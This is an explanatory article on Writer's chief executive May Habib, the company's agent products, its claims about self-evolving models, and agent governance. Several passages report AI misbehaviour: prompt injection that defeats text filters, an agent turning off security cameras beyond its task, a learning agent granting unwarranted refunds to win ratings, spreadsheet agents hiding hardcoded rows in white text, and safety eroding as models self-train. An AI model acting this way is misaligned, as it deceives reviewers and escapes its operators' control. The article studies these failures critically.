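# May Habib on AI agents, self-evolving models and the control of enterprise AI

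## May Habib, Writer and the move from text to agents, 2020 to 2024

May Habib is the co-founder and chief executive of Writer, a San Francisco company that sells artificial intelligence software to large businesses. Writer trains its own language models, called Palmyra, and since 2024 has centered its growth strategy on AI agents, systems that use other software to carry out tasks in several steps. Habib has argued in talks, articles and product launches that companies can give such agents real work if they keep the right controls in place. Her co-founder, Waseem AlShikh, is the chief technology officer and makes most of the company's technical claims, including those about models that keep learning after release.

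Habib's Lebanese family emigrated to Canada, and as the eldest child she often interpreted for them, according to *Founder Stories*, a profile by Writer investor Radical Ventures. In Chief's *From Finance to Tech*, she calls a love of language the common thread of her career. She studied economics and Near Eastern languages at Harvard, worked at the bank Lehman Brothers, and then spent four years at Mubadala, a Middle Eastern sovereign wealth fund. According to Contrary Research, which profiles private companies, her partnership with AlShikh began on Twitter, when she wrote to him about his work on machine translation. In 2013 the two started a translation company, Qordoba.

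Four years later, researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. They too had been working on translation, and Habib recalled in *The future of enterprise AI* (2024), Writer's recap of a webinar with her, that Qordoba was "in the heart of it". The founders turned Qordoba into Writer in 2020. Writer dates its launch to March, while Contrary Research puts the founding in August. The first product rewrote a company's text to fit its house style. Contrary Research reports that buyers were so wary of AI-written text that Habib took the slide about it out of her sales pitch. The release of ChatGPT at the end of 2022 changed their minds, and Writer's annual recurring revenue grew from $2 million that year to more than $47 million in 2024.

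By then Writer was selling a bundle of the Palmyra models, software that connects them to a customer's own documents, filters on the models' output, and AI Studio, a toolkit for building applications. On 12 November 2024 Writer (2024) announced that it had raised $200 million at a valuation of $1.9 billion, in a round led by Premji Invest, Radical Ventures and ICONIQ Growth. The previous round, about a year earlier, had reportedly valued it at $500 million to $750 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *Writer reels in $200M for its generative AI toolkit* (2024). In the announcement, Writer named Uber, Qualcomm, Prudential and Mars among its customers. It also reported that customers' average return was nine times their investment, but did not explain how it had measured this. Salesforce, Accenture and Vanguard were both customers and, directly or through a venture arm, investors, so their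 praise of Writer is not fully independent.

### From a draft to an action

A large language model (LLM) is an AI model trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce language. It builds its output from tokens, which are words or parts of words, and chooses each one by probability. Suppose an online shop uses an LLM to draft a description of a new phone, and the draft gives the wrong battery life. An employee who reads the draft before it goes on the site may catch the error. But if the model can publish directly to the site, the first person to read the error may be a customer.

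The underwear retailer AdoreMe used Writer's software to keep its product descriptions to a set length, according to Kevin Wei, writing for the company (*AI guardrails*, 2024). LLMs are bad at this because they process text as tokens rather than characters.

Tool calling lets a model that writes text also trigger actions in other software. Julien (2024), in *Introducing actions with Palmyra X4*, explains it with a product database. A developer gives the model the name, purpose and required input of a small program that looks up products by number. When a user asks for the name of product 12345, the model produces a request to run the program with that number. The customer's code runs it and adds the result to the conversation, and the model uses that result to write its answer. Since the model only makes a request, the customer's code can refuse it. Looking up a product doesn't change any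 data, but Julien's other examples include sending an email and updating a database, where a mistake has consequences outside the conversation.

Writer moved towards agents with Palmyra X4, which it released on 9 October 2024. In VentureBeat's *Writer's Palmyra X 004 takes the lead in AI function calling*, AlShikh described a change from assistants that provide information to "systems that can actually do work". Habib said in the press release that customers needed AI "to execute complex actions and workflows".

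Writer's main evidence at the launch was a Berkeley benchmark that tests whether a model picks the right tool and calls it correctly. Palmyra X4 scored 78.76%, nearly 20% ahead of the models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, by Writer's account. Writer stated in its press release that the model ranked at the top of the leaderboard, but on the same day Julien called these "early results" and noted that the listing was still to come. Even the best model in the comparison failed about one test item in five. If a job needed five calls in a row and each succeeded independently at the 78.76% rate, the whole job would succeed about 30% of the time. A company's own tools may be easier or harder than the benchmark's, and errors are rarely independent, but the calculation shows why a system that seems good at single actions can be poor at long tasks. Palmyra X4 is now near retirement. Amazon's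 *Writer releases new adaptive reasoning LLM Palmyra X5 with 1M context window* (2025) records its successor's arrival in April 2025, and AWS's *Palmyra X4*, a page of Amazon's cloud documentation, gives 9 March 2027 as the older model's end date.

An AI agent is a system in which a model pursues a goal over several steps, choosing and using software tools. An agent told to add a new phone to a shop's website might look up the specifications, write the page, publish it and email the sales team. In December 2024 Writer similarly defined an agent as a system that perceives its surroundings (a user's message, the available tools, stored data), reasons its way to a plan and executes it. Writer reserved "assistant" for a chat tool tied to company data and "app" for a tool with one narrow task.

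People can choose how much of that an agent does alone. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reproduces a scale adapted from work by the OECD, the club of mostly rich countries. At the lowest level, the system recommends and a person decides. At the next level, it proposes an action and waits for approval. At the top level, it acts with no human involvement. A careful employee would catch the shop's wrong battery figure at the first two levels, but nobody would have the chance to check it at the top level. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* relays the same concern from a large expert review, that greater autonomy makes it harder for people to step in before a failure does harm. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that an agent is often more likely to go along with a harmful request than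 the same LLM working as a chatbot.

### Why a model goes out of date

The battery figure could also be wrong simply because the manufacturer changed the battery after the model's training ended. An ordinary LLM is a static model, meaning that what it learned in training stays fixed until someone retrains it. Writer, introducing a video by AlShikh, calls most models "frozen in time". If a user types the new figure into a conversation, the model will use it there, but the model itself doesn't change, and the next conversation starts with the old figure.

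Retraining a model from scratch is prohibitively expensive, so researchers study a cheaper remedy, continuing the original training on newer text. Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, did this with six small open models, using web pages collected after each model's training data ended. They then tested the models with true-or-false and multiple-choice questions drawn from daily news. Five of the six improved on questions about events after the cutoff, and the average gain was 0.043 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models' general ability barely changed.

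The averages combine gains and losses. The model that gained most, OLMo2-7B, went from wrong to right on 25.3% of the true-or-false questions about newer events, and from right to wrong on 13.1%. A shop that retrained its model to fix the battery figure might find that the model now got the warranty terms wrong. Öncel and colleagues also attribute some of the good retention to their data. Well over half of the pages came from addresses that earlier web crawls had already visited, so the training repeated much old material. A company that trained only on its newest documents would not get that benefit.

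The other usual remedy is to change the text the model is given rather than the model itself. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a store of documents for passages relevant to a question and gives them to the model to use in its answer. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020) introduced the name and showed that swapping the document store updates the system's knowledge. Writer built its platform on a version of RAG that links facts in a graph, and the platform's answers cite their sources. RAG is the obvious choice for the phone shop, because once someone uploads the new specification sheet, the next description draws on it.

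RAG has trouble with facts that change over time, however. Liu, Cao and Li (2026), in *RAG or Learning?*, built a test from dated events between January 2024 and October 2025 and found that standard RAG struggled on it, as did several methods based on further training. One of their examples is the title of world's richest person, which four men held in that period, Larry Ellison for a single day. A question about one date has one right answer, but a search that matches by meaning handles dates poorly and may return any of the records. Last year's specification sheet matches a question about the phone nearly as well as this year's. AlShikh was by then proposing a third route, self-evolving models, which would store new facts internally while people used them.

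### Two kinds of guardrail

Guardrails are limits on what a model says or does. There are two kinds, which *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) calls internal and external safeguards. Developers create internal safeguards by training the model on examples of good answers, or by rewarding it for answers that people rate well, until it tends to refuse harmful requests. External safeguards are separate software that checks the text going into and coming out of the model. If someone asks the shop's system to claim falsely that the phone is safe for children to chew, a model with good internal safeguards declines to write the claim. With external safeguards, the model may write it, but a filter blocks it before the user sees it.

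Writer sells the external kind. Wei describes a mixture of fixed rules and classifiers (models that sort text into categories) that sits on top of the LLM and flags wording that breaks regulations, claims that need checking and off-brand language. Writer's *Guardrails*, a later help page, describes one set of checks that screens the user's message before it reaches the model and can block, for example, a credit card number. Another set screens the model's answer before the user sees it. The page also warns administrators that if they delete a guardrail, the agents that used it will keep working without it.

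The two kinds fail in different ways. Internal guardrails are learned, so anything that changes what the model has learned can weaken them. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that attempts to get harmful output from two open models, LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B, succeeded more often after further training on harmless material (maths problems, sentiment labels and computer code). *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) treats this weakening as a structural property of such training, not merely a result of bad data. This is a problem for any model that keeps learning in use, because its guardrails can weaken without anyone intending it.

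External guardrails keep working when the model changes, but they check only its text. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) points to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. By the time a filter examines the answer, the hidden instructions have already taken effect. Text filters are also poorly suited to checking actions. For example, an instruction to publish page 12345 contains nothing toxic or private, whatever is on the page. *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (2026) therefore argues for another layer of checks between the action a model proposes and the company system that would carry it out.

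### What Habib expected of agents and people

In the webinar that Writer wrote up on 6 December 2024, Habib discussed the role of people in this work. The recap describes two roles. "Inspection" means checking what the AI has produced, and "architecture" means designing the workflow, including the points at which someone must inspect. Its example is a future agent that sends personalized marketing emails. The architect adds a step in which an employee reads a few of them, "but not all of them", until the company trusts the system.

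Habib predicted that most jobs would come to involve shaping such workflows, with less manual input and inspection than now. "You are architecting the flow of human work," she said of someone redesigning how a firm produces investor reports. She offered no date or figures, and according to the recap, much of this was hypothetical. However, Writer thought that some industries would get more from assistants than from agents, and that pharmaceutical researchers, for instance, mainly needed help with desk research.

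The prediction still has a problem, because the employee who catches the wrong battery life is doing inspection, the work Habib expected to shrink. Reading a sample finds common errors but usually misses rare ones. If one email in a hundred is wrong, someone who reads five has about a 5% chance of seeing a bad one. So the architect has to know in advance which errors matter and where they will occur, and the recap contains little about how to do that.

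Her year-end post two weeks later, *Built for scale* (2024), was mostly a review of products. By then Writer had 300 staff and more than 250 enterprise customers. Habib named "more efficient models capable of autonomous actions" as the next frontier and presented Palmyra X4 as progress towards it. The post discusses people's jobs only in general phrases about new ways of working. It is more specific about control, listing guardrails and a display of the model's reasoning among the features that let customers expand their use of AI with confidence.

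Habib sells the controls that she says companies need. She had made the case for them in Fortune that May, in *I've read over 100 AI requests for proposals from major companies* (2024). She wrote that setting common guardrails was ultimately a job for government, but for now fell to "AI vendors and our enterprise customers". She divided the duties among vendors, customers and governments, though her four worked examples cover only the first two. She disclosed that the requests for proposals had shaped Writer's own safety programs. Radical Ventures lists controls and auditability among the reasons customers choose Writer.

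Habib may still be right about the need. Buyers ask about privacy, bias and downtime before any sale, and Runtime's *Writer's May Habib* describes many companies as hesitant to put an LLM's output in front of customers at all. But the companies that contact Writer are already shopping for a product like Writer's, so their requests are weak evidence of what businesses generally need. They are even weaker evidence that the product is enough, and the research on text filters gives buyers some reason to doubt that it is.

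## Models that keep learning after release, 2024 to 2026

*Introducing self-evolving models* (AlShikh, 2024) described Writer's design for such models eight days after the company announced its $200 million funding round. AlShikh argued that ever larger models were bringing smaller gains at rising cost, and wrote that Writer had spent six months on an alternative. A model that updated itself would spare customers the retraining that a static model needs.

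### Memory inside the model

An LLM passes text through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets every token draw on information from other tokens, with more weight on the relevant ones. For example, in "the phone is light and its battery lasts two days", the token "its" can draw heavily on "phone". In an ordinary model, attention can use only the text of the current conversation. AlShikh's design gives each layer a memory pool that attention can also use, so a fact from last week's conversation can affect today's answer even if nobody types it again.

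To select what to store, the model assigns uncertainty scores to its input and prioritizes whatever is unfamiliar. A self-update step then merges the new material into the existing memory. In AlShikh's example, a user wants a product page for a new phone, the NovaPhone, and mentions its "adaptive screen brightness". This feature is new to the model, so the model flags it as something to learn and adds it to memory while writing the page. The model can then use the fact the next time this user asks about the phone.

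An uncertainty score identifies information that is new to the model, whether or not it is true. If the user typed the wrong battery life for the NovaPhone, that figure would be as unfamiliar to the model as the right one, and AlShikh described no step for checking it. He did warn that without safeguards the models might absorb "unverified, harmful, or sensitive information".

AlShikh gave no equations or sizes. *MEMORYLLM* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) had described a similar design in detail that February. It shows how such a memory can work, though AlShikh doesn't mention it and there is no public evidence that Writer used it. Wang and colleagues started with Llama 2, an open model from Meta with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They gave each of its 32 layers 7,680 memory tokens, which added about a billion parameters. When new text arrives, each layer processes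 it together with its 256 newest memory tokens and produces 256 new ones, which replace 256 of the layer's memory tokens chosen at random. The original 7 billion parameters never change. The Information reported that Writer's models update their parameters after deployment, which would fit a design like this if the memory counts as parameters, as it does for Wang and colleagues.

Each update deletes one thirtieth of the pool, so after 30 updates about 36% of the tokens that held an older fact remain. In tests, the model could still answer some questions about a passage 20 updates later, though it did worse than this arithmetic predicts. It also went through 650,000 updates without getting worse at questions about the latest passage.

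However, storing one fact could disturb others. After Wang and colleagues fed the model deliberately false statements, it gave the false answer 98.5% of the time, or 82.2% when they reworded the question. But its accuracy on unrelated facts fell from 82.1% to 57.0%. There was no such fall on a second, easier set of facts.

The analyst firm HFS Research reports in *Writer's self-learning LLM highlights new emphasis on cutting the costs* that Writer's own architecture adds 10% to 20% to the initial training cost, and that its memory can hold five to six years of updates for a typical company. HFS doesn't explain how much a typical company learns in a year, and it warns that a fast-changing company may need more memory. If Writer's memory works like MemoryLLM's, it would never run out of space, but old facts would gradually fade, so the useful figure would be how long a fact lasts.

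### Taking the same test three times

AlShikh's main evidence of learning was a chart showing that the model's scores on maths and reasoning benchmarks rose each time it was tested. HFS reports that accuracy went from 25% to 75% within three rounds of the same benchmarks.

Suppose a model gets 25 of a benchmark's 100 questions right. If it then stores the answers to 50 of the others, it will score 75 on a later round without having become any better at maths. A model that had worked out general methods could also score 75, so the score doesn't show which happened. It also matters whether the model saw the correct answers between rounds, which neither AlShikh nor HFS reported.

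A held-out test would show whether the model had memorised answers or learned a method. Testers would let it practise on 50 of the questions and then test it on the other 50. A model that had learned a method would improve on both sets, while one that had only memorised would do much better on the questions it had practised and no better on the rest.

Memorising is still useful to a company like the phone shop, which wants a model that memorises the battery life. But such a company should ask for the fact in different words some weeks later, and check that the model still gets the warranty terms right. A rising score on a repeated maths test is very little evidence that the model would pass these checks.

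### The fall on R-Judge

AlShikh also reported that after learning from web data, self-evolving models scored 21.3% on a safety benchmark called R-Judge, compared with 66.7% for "traditional methods". He took this to suggest that the models had "learned to override the guardrails" from their original training.

*R-Judge* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2024) introduced the benchmark, which consists of 569 records of AI agents at work, each with a user's instruction, the agent's actions and their results. In one, a user who is leaving home asks the agent to turn off the electrical devices, and the agent also turns off the security cameras. The model under test reads the record, writes an analysis and labels the agent's behaviour safe or unsafe. The benchmark's main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. Random guessing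 scores 51.3%.

R-Judge measures whether a model recognises danger in records of an agent's behaviour, not whether it refuses harmful requests. A model can be good at detecting harmful text and still miss this kind of danger. Llama Guard, which Meta trained to detect harmful text, scored 91.5% on Meta's own test of harmful content, but Yuan and colleagues found that its first version scored 0.66% on R-Judge because it labelled almost every record safe. Six ordinary models that don't update themselves scored between 17% and 29%, mostly because they too missed unsafe records. Writer's 21.3% would fall within that range.

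The score also depends heavily on the prompt. ChatGPT's score fell from 45.0% to 20.1% when Yuan and colleagues added two worked examples to its instructions, and rose to 70.6% when they added a list of risk types instead. Its training was the same each time. A memory full of web text might similarly shift a model's score without changing its guardrails.

Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a model that called every record unsafe would get an F1 score of 69.0%. AlShikh didn't state whether his figures were F1 scores, but if they were, the traditional methods did slightly worse than that, at 66.7%.

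AlShikh's explanation could still be right. A 45-point fall is also serious in itself for an agent that has to notice when it is about to do damage, and *StepGuard* (2026) still used R-Judge to test models that screen agents' behaviour. But the score doesn't show that the models overrode anything. To show that, Writer would have to give the same model harmful requests before and after it learned from the web, and count the refusals.

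The post leaves out most of what another researcher would need to check the result. AlShikh didn't name the model or give its size. He didn't say what the "traditional methods" were, which web pages the model learned from, how many there were, or how he prompted the model. He also didn't give the model's score before it read the pages, so nobody outside Writer can tell how much of the gap came from learning.

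### A beta, a promise and no release

Because of these risks, AlShikh wrote, Writer was limiting the models to "internal testing and experimentation" while it developed guardrails for them. HFS, however, reported that two unnamed customers were testing the technology in beta. They may have joined after AlShikh's post, or Writer may have regarded a closely supervised trial as internal. HFS advised companies to keep any experiments away from their own customers.

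In March 2025 Habib told Runtime that self-evolving models were Writer's next innovation and "the path to super intelligence", because they could "learn from every wrong interaction". By superintelligence she meant technology inside a company that knows more than any one person, and she expected it very soon. This is a modest definition, since the word usually means AI that far exceeds people at almost everything. She added that such a system "is controllable, and it has to be observable" to work at scale.

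She gave no evidence for the first half of that claim, and four months earlier her co-founder had withheld the models because Writer didn't yet have adequate controls for them. The second half is a requirement that this design makes hard to meet. With RAG, an employee who finds the wrong battery life can open the source document and correct it. A memory pool like MemoryLLM's consists of long lists of numbers spread over 32 layers, which nobody can read like a document. A log of the agent's actions would show that it had published the wrong figure, but might not show which earlier conversation the figure came from.

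At the launch of Writer's agent platform in April 2025, AlShikh used a maze to demonstrate self-evolving models. Ordinary models repeated their mistakes, while self-evolving models remembered their failures and found better routes. If the self-evolving models were retrying the same maze, the demonstration has the same weakness as the repeated benchmarks. Remembering dead ends is useful, but a new maze would better test whether the models had learned to solve mazes. According to VentureBeat, Writer expected to be piloting the models by the end of the year.

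Later that month, the analyst Patience (2025) wrote in *Can Writer's Self-Evolving Models Redefine How Enterprises Deploy AI?* that Palmyra X4 already had the self-evolving architecture. This is hard to reconcile with AlShikh's account, because Palmyra X4 was on sale before he announced that no self-evolving model was available to the public, and a pilot would hardly have been news if customers already had the technology. Patience also wrote that the concept "remains to be proven at scale".

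There is no public record that the pilot took place, or that Writer had released a self-evolving model by December 2026. Writer's *Advancing AI for the enterprise* lists its research up to July 2026 and includes nothing on the architecture after AlShikh's original post. The beta offered in Writer's *Agentic AI in the enterprise*, a page promoting his talk on the subject, was for a tool to build agents. When Writer released its next flagship model, Palmyra X6, in August 2026, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported gains in cost, speed and quality.

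Habib still held the broader ambition. In *How WRITER is building for the era of AI-native enterprise* (2026), a profile by Writer investor Insight Partners, she described an "enterprise brain" that would give agents a company's accumulated knowledge. She also asked what would happen if Writer could "put a database in an LLM", an idea close to what AlShikh had described in 2024.

### Writer's later research

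Writer did publish a detailed paper on self-improvement, but its method is different. In *Reflect, Retry, Reward*, Bensal, Jamil and colleagues (2025), including AlShikh, trained models to learn from their errors. The model attempts a task, and an automatic checker marks the answer right or wrong. If the answer is wrong, the model writes a short comment on its mistake and tries again with the comment in view. If the second attempt succeeds, training rewards the comment and not the answer, so that the model gets better at diagnosing mistakes in general.

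One task was to choose the right software tool and call it correctly. The other was to reach a target number by arithmetic, for example to make 10 out of 2, 3 and 4. Bensal and colleagues tested the models on separate sets of 12,000 tool calls and 15,000 arithmetic problems. Training raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's first-attempt score on the arithmetic problems from 6.0% to 34.9%. With a second attempt allowed, a trained model with 7 billion parameters scored 77.3% on the tool calls, just ahead of a model ten times its size without this training. The 2024 post lacked this kind of evidence, though the tests covered new problems of a familiar type. Bensal and colleagues left for future work the question of whether the skill carries over from one task to another.

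The method needs a task with a clear right answer, which writing a product description doesn't have. It also failed with one of the smaller models, which never learned to correct its tool calls. The training did little harm to other abilities. Most scores on four general benchmarks fell by less than a point, but none of the four tests whether a model refuses harmful requests. Once the training ends, the model is static again. In *Reflect, retry, reward*, a post for Writer, Bensal (2025) called the work a critical step towards models that improve through "introspection and self-evolution", which implies that self-evolution is still to come.

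A year later Writer published *How personalized context quietly degrades AI accuracy* (2026), a study of sycophancy in AI systems that remember their users. It appeared on 10 June, although the company's research list dates it 23 July. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to go along with a user's mistaken belief. The researchers simulated conversations in which a user asserted something false, saved them, and later asked a related question. They tested five models and three commercial memory products, which store notes as text outside the model. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 went along with the user on 1.6% of a set of moral questions when it had the full earlier conversation, and on 40.2% when it had notes from one of the memory products.

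The notes were the main cause. *Recalling Too Well* (2026), the paper behind this part of the post, traces the problem to the step that extracts facts from a conversation. The software kept the user's claim and discarded the model's correction. Keeping the model's side reduced the problem, and replacing the notes with a prose summary brought the rate down to 12.8%. The paper's conversations were artificial, but *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) independently found a similar effect. A misleading note about the user raised one model's sycophancy rate from 24.3% to 52.3%.

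None of these systems stores facts inside the model, so the percentages don't apply to AlShikh's design, but the same mistake could occur there. If a user insists on the wrong battery life for the NovaPhone and the model's reply disputes it, a self-update that stores the claim without the reply would leave the model with a false fact.

### Safety loss in agents that learn

Researchers outside Writer have since run the before-and-after comparison that the R-Judge result lacks. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied a coding agent that saves strategies from past jobs as text and consults them later. The share of requests for harmful code that it refused fell from 99.4% before it had any saved strategies to 54.4% after three rounds of ordinary software repairs, although the model inside the agent did not change.

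Shao and colleagues also tested models that change their own parameters by practising on tasks they set themselves. All of them became less safe, even though the practice material contained nothing openly harmful. For one model, extra safety training raised the share of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before the self-training. These findings support AlShikh's worry about guardrails much better than his own figure does.

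*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives a hypothetical calculation in which each round of learning removes 1% of a system's safety, too little for a routine check to detect. After 50 rounds, about 40% would be gone. The decline need not be gradual. Shao and colleagues ran a simulated customer-service agent whose behaviour was stable for more than 50 rounds. Then it granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating for it, and began to treat refunds as the way to earn high ratings. Habib wanted models that learn from every wrong interaction, but this agent learned the wrong lesson from a mistake that had pleased the customer.

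*SEABench* (2026) criticises the study for comparing overall scores without tracing particular failures to what the agent had learned. The objection has some force, because the R-Judge experiments showed that adding text to a prompt can change a model's behaviour regardless of the text's content. A comparison with unrelated text of the same length would help.

In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let agents save reusable procedures, or skills, from tasks that included unsafe instructions. They then wiped everything except the skills and gave the agents harmless tasks in a new session. All 21 combinations of agent and learning method had saved unsafe skills, and 15 went on to cause harm in the new session. Checking each skill when the agent saved it and again when it retrieved it cut the rate of harm from about a fifth to 4.0%, with almost no loss of usefulness.

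That check works on skills that the agent stores separately and can look up one at a time. In a memory pool like MemoryLLM's, attention draws on all the stored tokens at once, so there is no separate retrieval step where a bad one could be blocked. Most of the checking would have to happen before the model absorbed the text.

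## How Habib said companies should supervise agents, 2025

At a conference in March 2025, Habib told Runtime that two kinds of agents were spreading through large companies. Some did work that nobody had done before. Others took over work that people and software already did, and companies found these much harder to introduce.

Her easy case was a major hotel chain with 20,000 websites. An agent updated the sites by itself, using data on search rankings, and alerted a person only when a change might break something. No employee had been doing this, so nobody had to work differently, and the data was already in the chain's systems. This works only if the agent recognises risky changes. If it misses the danger on one site in a thousand, 20 hotels have a broken page that nobody knows about. But someone can usually restore a web page, so this is a sensible place to start.

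The hard cases included deciding insurance claims, summarising medical records and answering customer support requests. Companies had already automated much of this work. Habib estimated that the 5% to 15% of cases that still needed a person took up 80% to 90% of the effort.

Suppose an insurer spends 1,000 hours on 1,000 claims, and 100 of them need a person. If those 100 take 800 hours, or eight hours each, the other 900 take 200 hours, or about 13 minutes each. An agent that handled every routine claim perfectly would save at most 200 hours, while one that halved the time spent on the difficult claims would save 400. At the top of Habib's range, 50 claims would take 900 hours, and automating the rest would save at most 100.

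An agent could therefore help most with the difficult claims, but it also has the least information about how to handle them. Habib explained that companies have no written procedures for these claims, because the knowledge is in employees' heads and extracting it is slow. She had seen such projects take off mainly in a crisis, for example when a supply problem overwhelmed a support team, but that is also when a company has the least time to test an agent. The agent must also recognise which claims are difficult. If it treats five of the 100 as routine, five customers get a decision that no person has checked.

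A month later VentureBeat quoted what Habib had told Forbes about agents and jobs: "Ten percent of the headcount is going to be enough." By her own figures, that would happen only if agents took over much of the difficult work.

### AI HQ

Writer launched AI HQ, its platform for building, running and supervising agents, on 10 April 2025. Business staff could build agents in its Agent Builder by connecting ready-made blocks on a screen, and developers could add code where needed. A library offered more than 100 finished agents, including one that summarised patient records. "Process mapping is the new prompt engineering," Habib said at the launch, meaning that designing the whole workflow now mattered more than wording one instruction well.

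Writer's *Introducing your AI HQ* (2025) lists the supervision tools. They provide observability, the industry's term for records and displays that let people see what an agent did. Suppose the phone shop's agent publishes the wrong battery life. A log shows that it published the page, and when. An execution trace shows the steps that led there, so an administrator might discover that the agent had opened last year's specification sheet. The administrator can then use data permissions to stop it from opening old sheets. In its launch announcement (2025), Writer also promised anomaly detection, which looks for unusual activity. That might catch an agent that suddenly published 500 pages, but probably not one that published a single page with a plausible wrong number.

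Of these tools, only permissions prevent problems on their own. Logs and traces help after a problem has occurred, and an alert helps only if someone acts on it in time.

The supervision tools and Agent Builder were in beta until 25 June 2025, when Writer opened them to all customers. During the beta, HFS Research's *Bridge the chasm between business and IT with Writer's AI HQ* reported that Writer had yet to add versioning and rollback, which let a company return an agent to an earlier state, and switches to control whether agents built on self-evolving models could learn. HFS advised companies to plan for reversibility before giving agents high-stakes work. TechTarget's *GenAI vendor Writer releases agentic platform for business* recommended a long trial in the buyer's own environment.

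### Managing agents that "don't reliably follow rules"

In June 2025, at VentureBeat's VB Transform conference, Habib gave her fullest account of how agents differ from other software. "Agents don't reliably follow rules," she said. She explained that they interpret and adapt, and that their behaviour emerges only in real use. She therefore wanted companies to give an agent a goal and the context for its decisions, instead of the fixed series of steps they would normally specify.

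For example, many customers asked for an agent to help their lawyers review and mark up contracts. She considered that goal too open-ended and would design the agent to reduce the time lawyers spent on the work. If a contract takes four hours without the agent and two with it, the company can see the gain. But an agent that overlooks half the risky clauses also saves time, because the lawyers have less to discuss. The company therefore needs a second measure, such as how many known risky clauses the agent misses in old contracts. The simulated customer-service agent, judged only on ratings, learned to give refunds to get high ones.

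Habib also warned that an agent's behavior can change when its code has not. "It can feel like we are debugging ghosts," she said. The supplier may update the model, a colleague may add documents to the store the agent searches, or another company may alter a tool the agent calls. If the legal department uploads a new standard contract with a higher limit on liability, the agent may stop objecting to clauses it rejected a week earlier. A programmer who checks the history of the code will find no change.

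Her remedy was to keep versions of everything that shapes an agent's behaviour, including prompts, model settings, tool descriptions and memory settings, and to trace each run in full. A team could then compare this week's setup with last week's and rerun the same old contracts after every change. This is good advice, though HFS Research had found that spring that AI HQ still lacked versioning, among other features. The advice would also be hard to apply to a self-evolving model, which could become a new version with every conversation.

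Habib predicted a "scaling cliff" for companies that kept their old methods. VentureBeat quoted her as saying that companies reach it when their "ability to manage agents responsibly really outstrips the pace of development" in their departments. She presumably meant the reverse, that development outstrips management, since a company that can manage more agents than it builds has no problem. For example, if departments launch ten agents a month and the company can properly check only four, it will have 72 unchecked agents after a year. Writer was still helping most clients build agents one at a time, so that they could first decide who owned and audited each one.

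Habib's standard for testing agents was "behavioral confidence" rather than perfection. Testers should ask whether the agent behaved well and whether its fail-safes worked. She didn't say how much confidence was enough. If an agent reviews 50 old contracts without a serious error, its true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 contracts without a serious error, and the result applies to future contracts only if they resemble the old ones.

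### Writer's test of when to refuse

Writer had published a test of one fail-safe in February 2025. *Expect the Unexpected* (Kamble, Russak and colleagues, 2025), which AlShikh co-wrote, introduced FailSafeQA, a benchmark that measures whether a model answers financial questions when it can and refuses when it can't. Each of its 220 examples pairs a question with a long extract from an American company's annual report.

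Kamble and colleagues altered each example in six ways. For four of these, they misspelled the question, cut it down to search terms, reworded it as someone without financial training might, or added errors typical of scanning to the document. A good model should still answer correctly. For the other two, they removed the document or replaced it with an irrelevant one, and the model should decline to answer and explain why.

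A model gets credit for robustness on an example only if it answers the original question and all four altered versions acceptably. The other main score, context grounding, is the share of unanswerable cases that the model handles properly. Among 24 models, OpenAI's o3-mini was the most robust at 90%, but it made up information in 41% of the unanswerable cases. Writer's finance model, Palmyra-Fin, had the best grounding score, 80%, and a robustness score of 83%, but it still failed about a third of the time when it was given no document. Ordinary software can detect a failed upload before the question reaches the model, as Kamble and colleagues point out, but not that someone has uploaded the wrong report.

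Palmyra-Fin came first with a combined score of 0.81, against 0.80 for Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from China. The score gives extra weight to refusing, which is reasonable in finance, where an invented figure can be costly. But if the two abilities counted equally, the published figures would put the Qwen model ahead, at 0.82 to 0.81. Another Qwen model graded the answers, which may have biased the results towards Qwen models.

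More importantly, every model was better at answering than at refusing. In *FinTrust*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2025) put the same questions to newer models, including GPT-4.1, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and found the same weakness. In a separate test, they removed the numbers a question depended on, and GPT-4.1 still answered confidently 30% of the time. Writer's research list, which runs to July 2026, includes no update of FailSafeQA.

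FailSafeQA tests single answers, whereas Habib was talking about agents that complete whole tasks. *FrontierFinance* (2026) comes closer. In its benchmark, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 built financial models, the spreadsheets that analysts use for forecasts. The agents extracted information well and worked about 20 times faster than human analysts. But they often replaced formulas with fixed numbers, so spreadsheets that looked finished couldn't be updated. One agent built about 88 hidden rows, with labels in white text, to imitate a standard spreadsheet function. A reviewer who checked only the totals would miss this.

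### The Agentic Compact

Later in 2025 Writer collected its advice in a framework of six commitments. In *The Agentic Compact*, Habib argued that companies had two kinds of rulebook and that neither suited agents. Responsible-AI frameworks dealt with models that produce outputs, not with agents that act. Compliance checklists for business software were written for systems that follow predictable rules, and she called applying such a checklist to an agent "a category error in risk management".

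Her essay is undated. Writer's *The agentic AI governance playbook*, which sets out the six commitments at length, is later than 29 July 2025, because it mentions Action Agent, a more autonomous product that Writer launched that day. Writer offers the full white paper through a sign-up form.

| Commitment | Habib's question | What Writer offers |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and containment | Could you tell your board with certainty how you would contain a rogue agent? | Limits on actions and data; permissions by role |
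| Transparency | Do you know why your agents operate as they do, or only what they do? | Cited sources; model documentation; one place to view an agent's settings |
| Explainability | Can you trace an action back to a business goal? | Readable logs and step-by-step replays |
| Observability | Do you monitor agents in real time and connect this to business results? | Live risk scores and dashboards |
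| Workforce education | Are you investing in your team or only cutting costs? | Tools for non-programmers; training |
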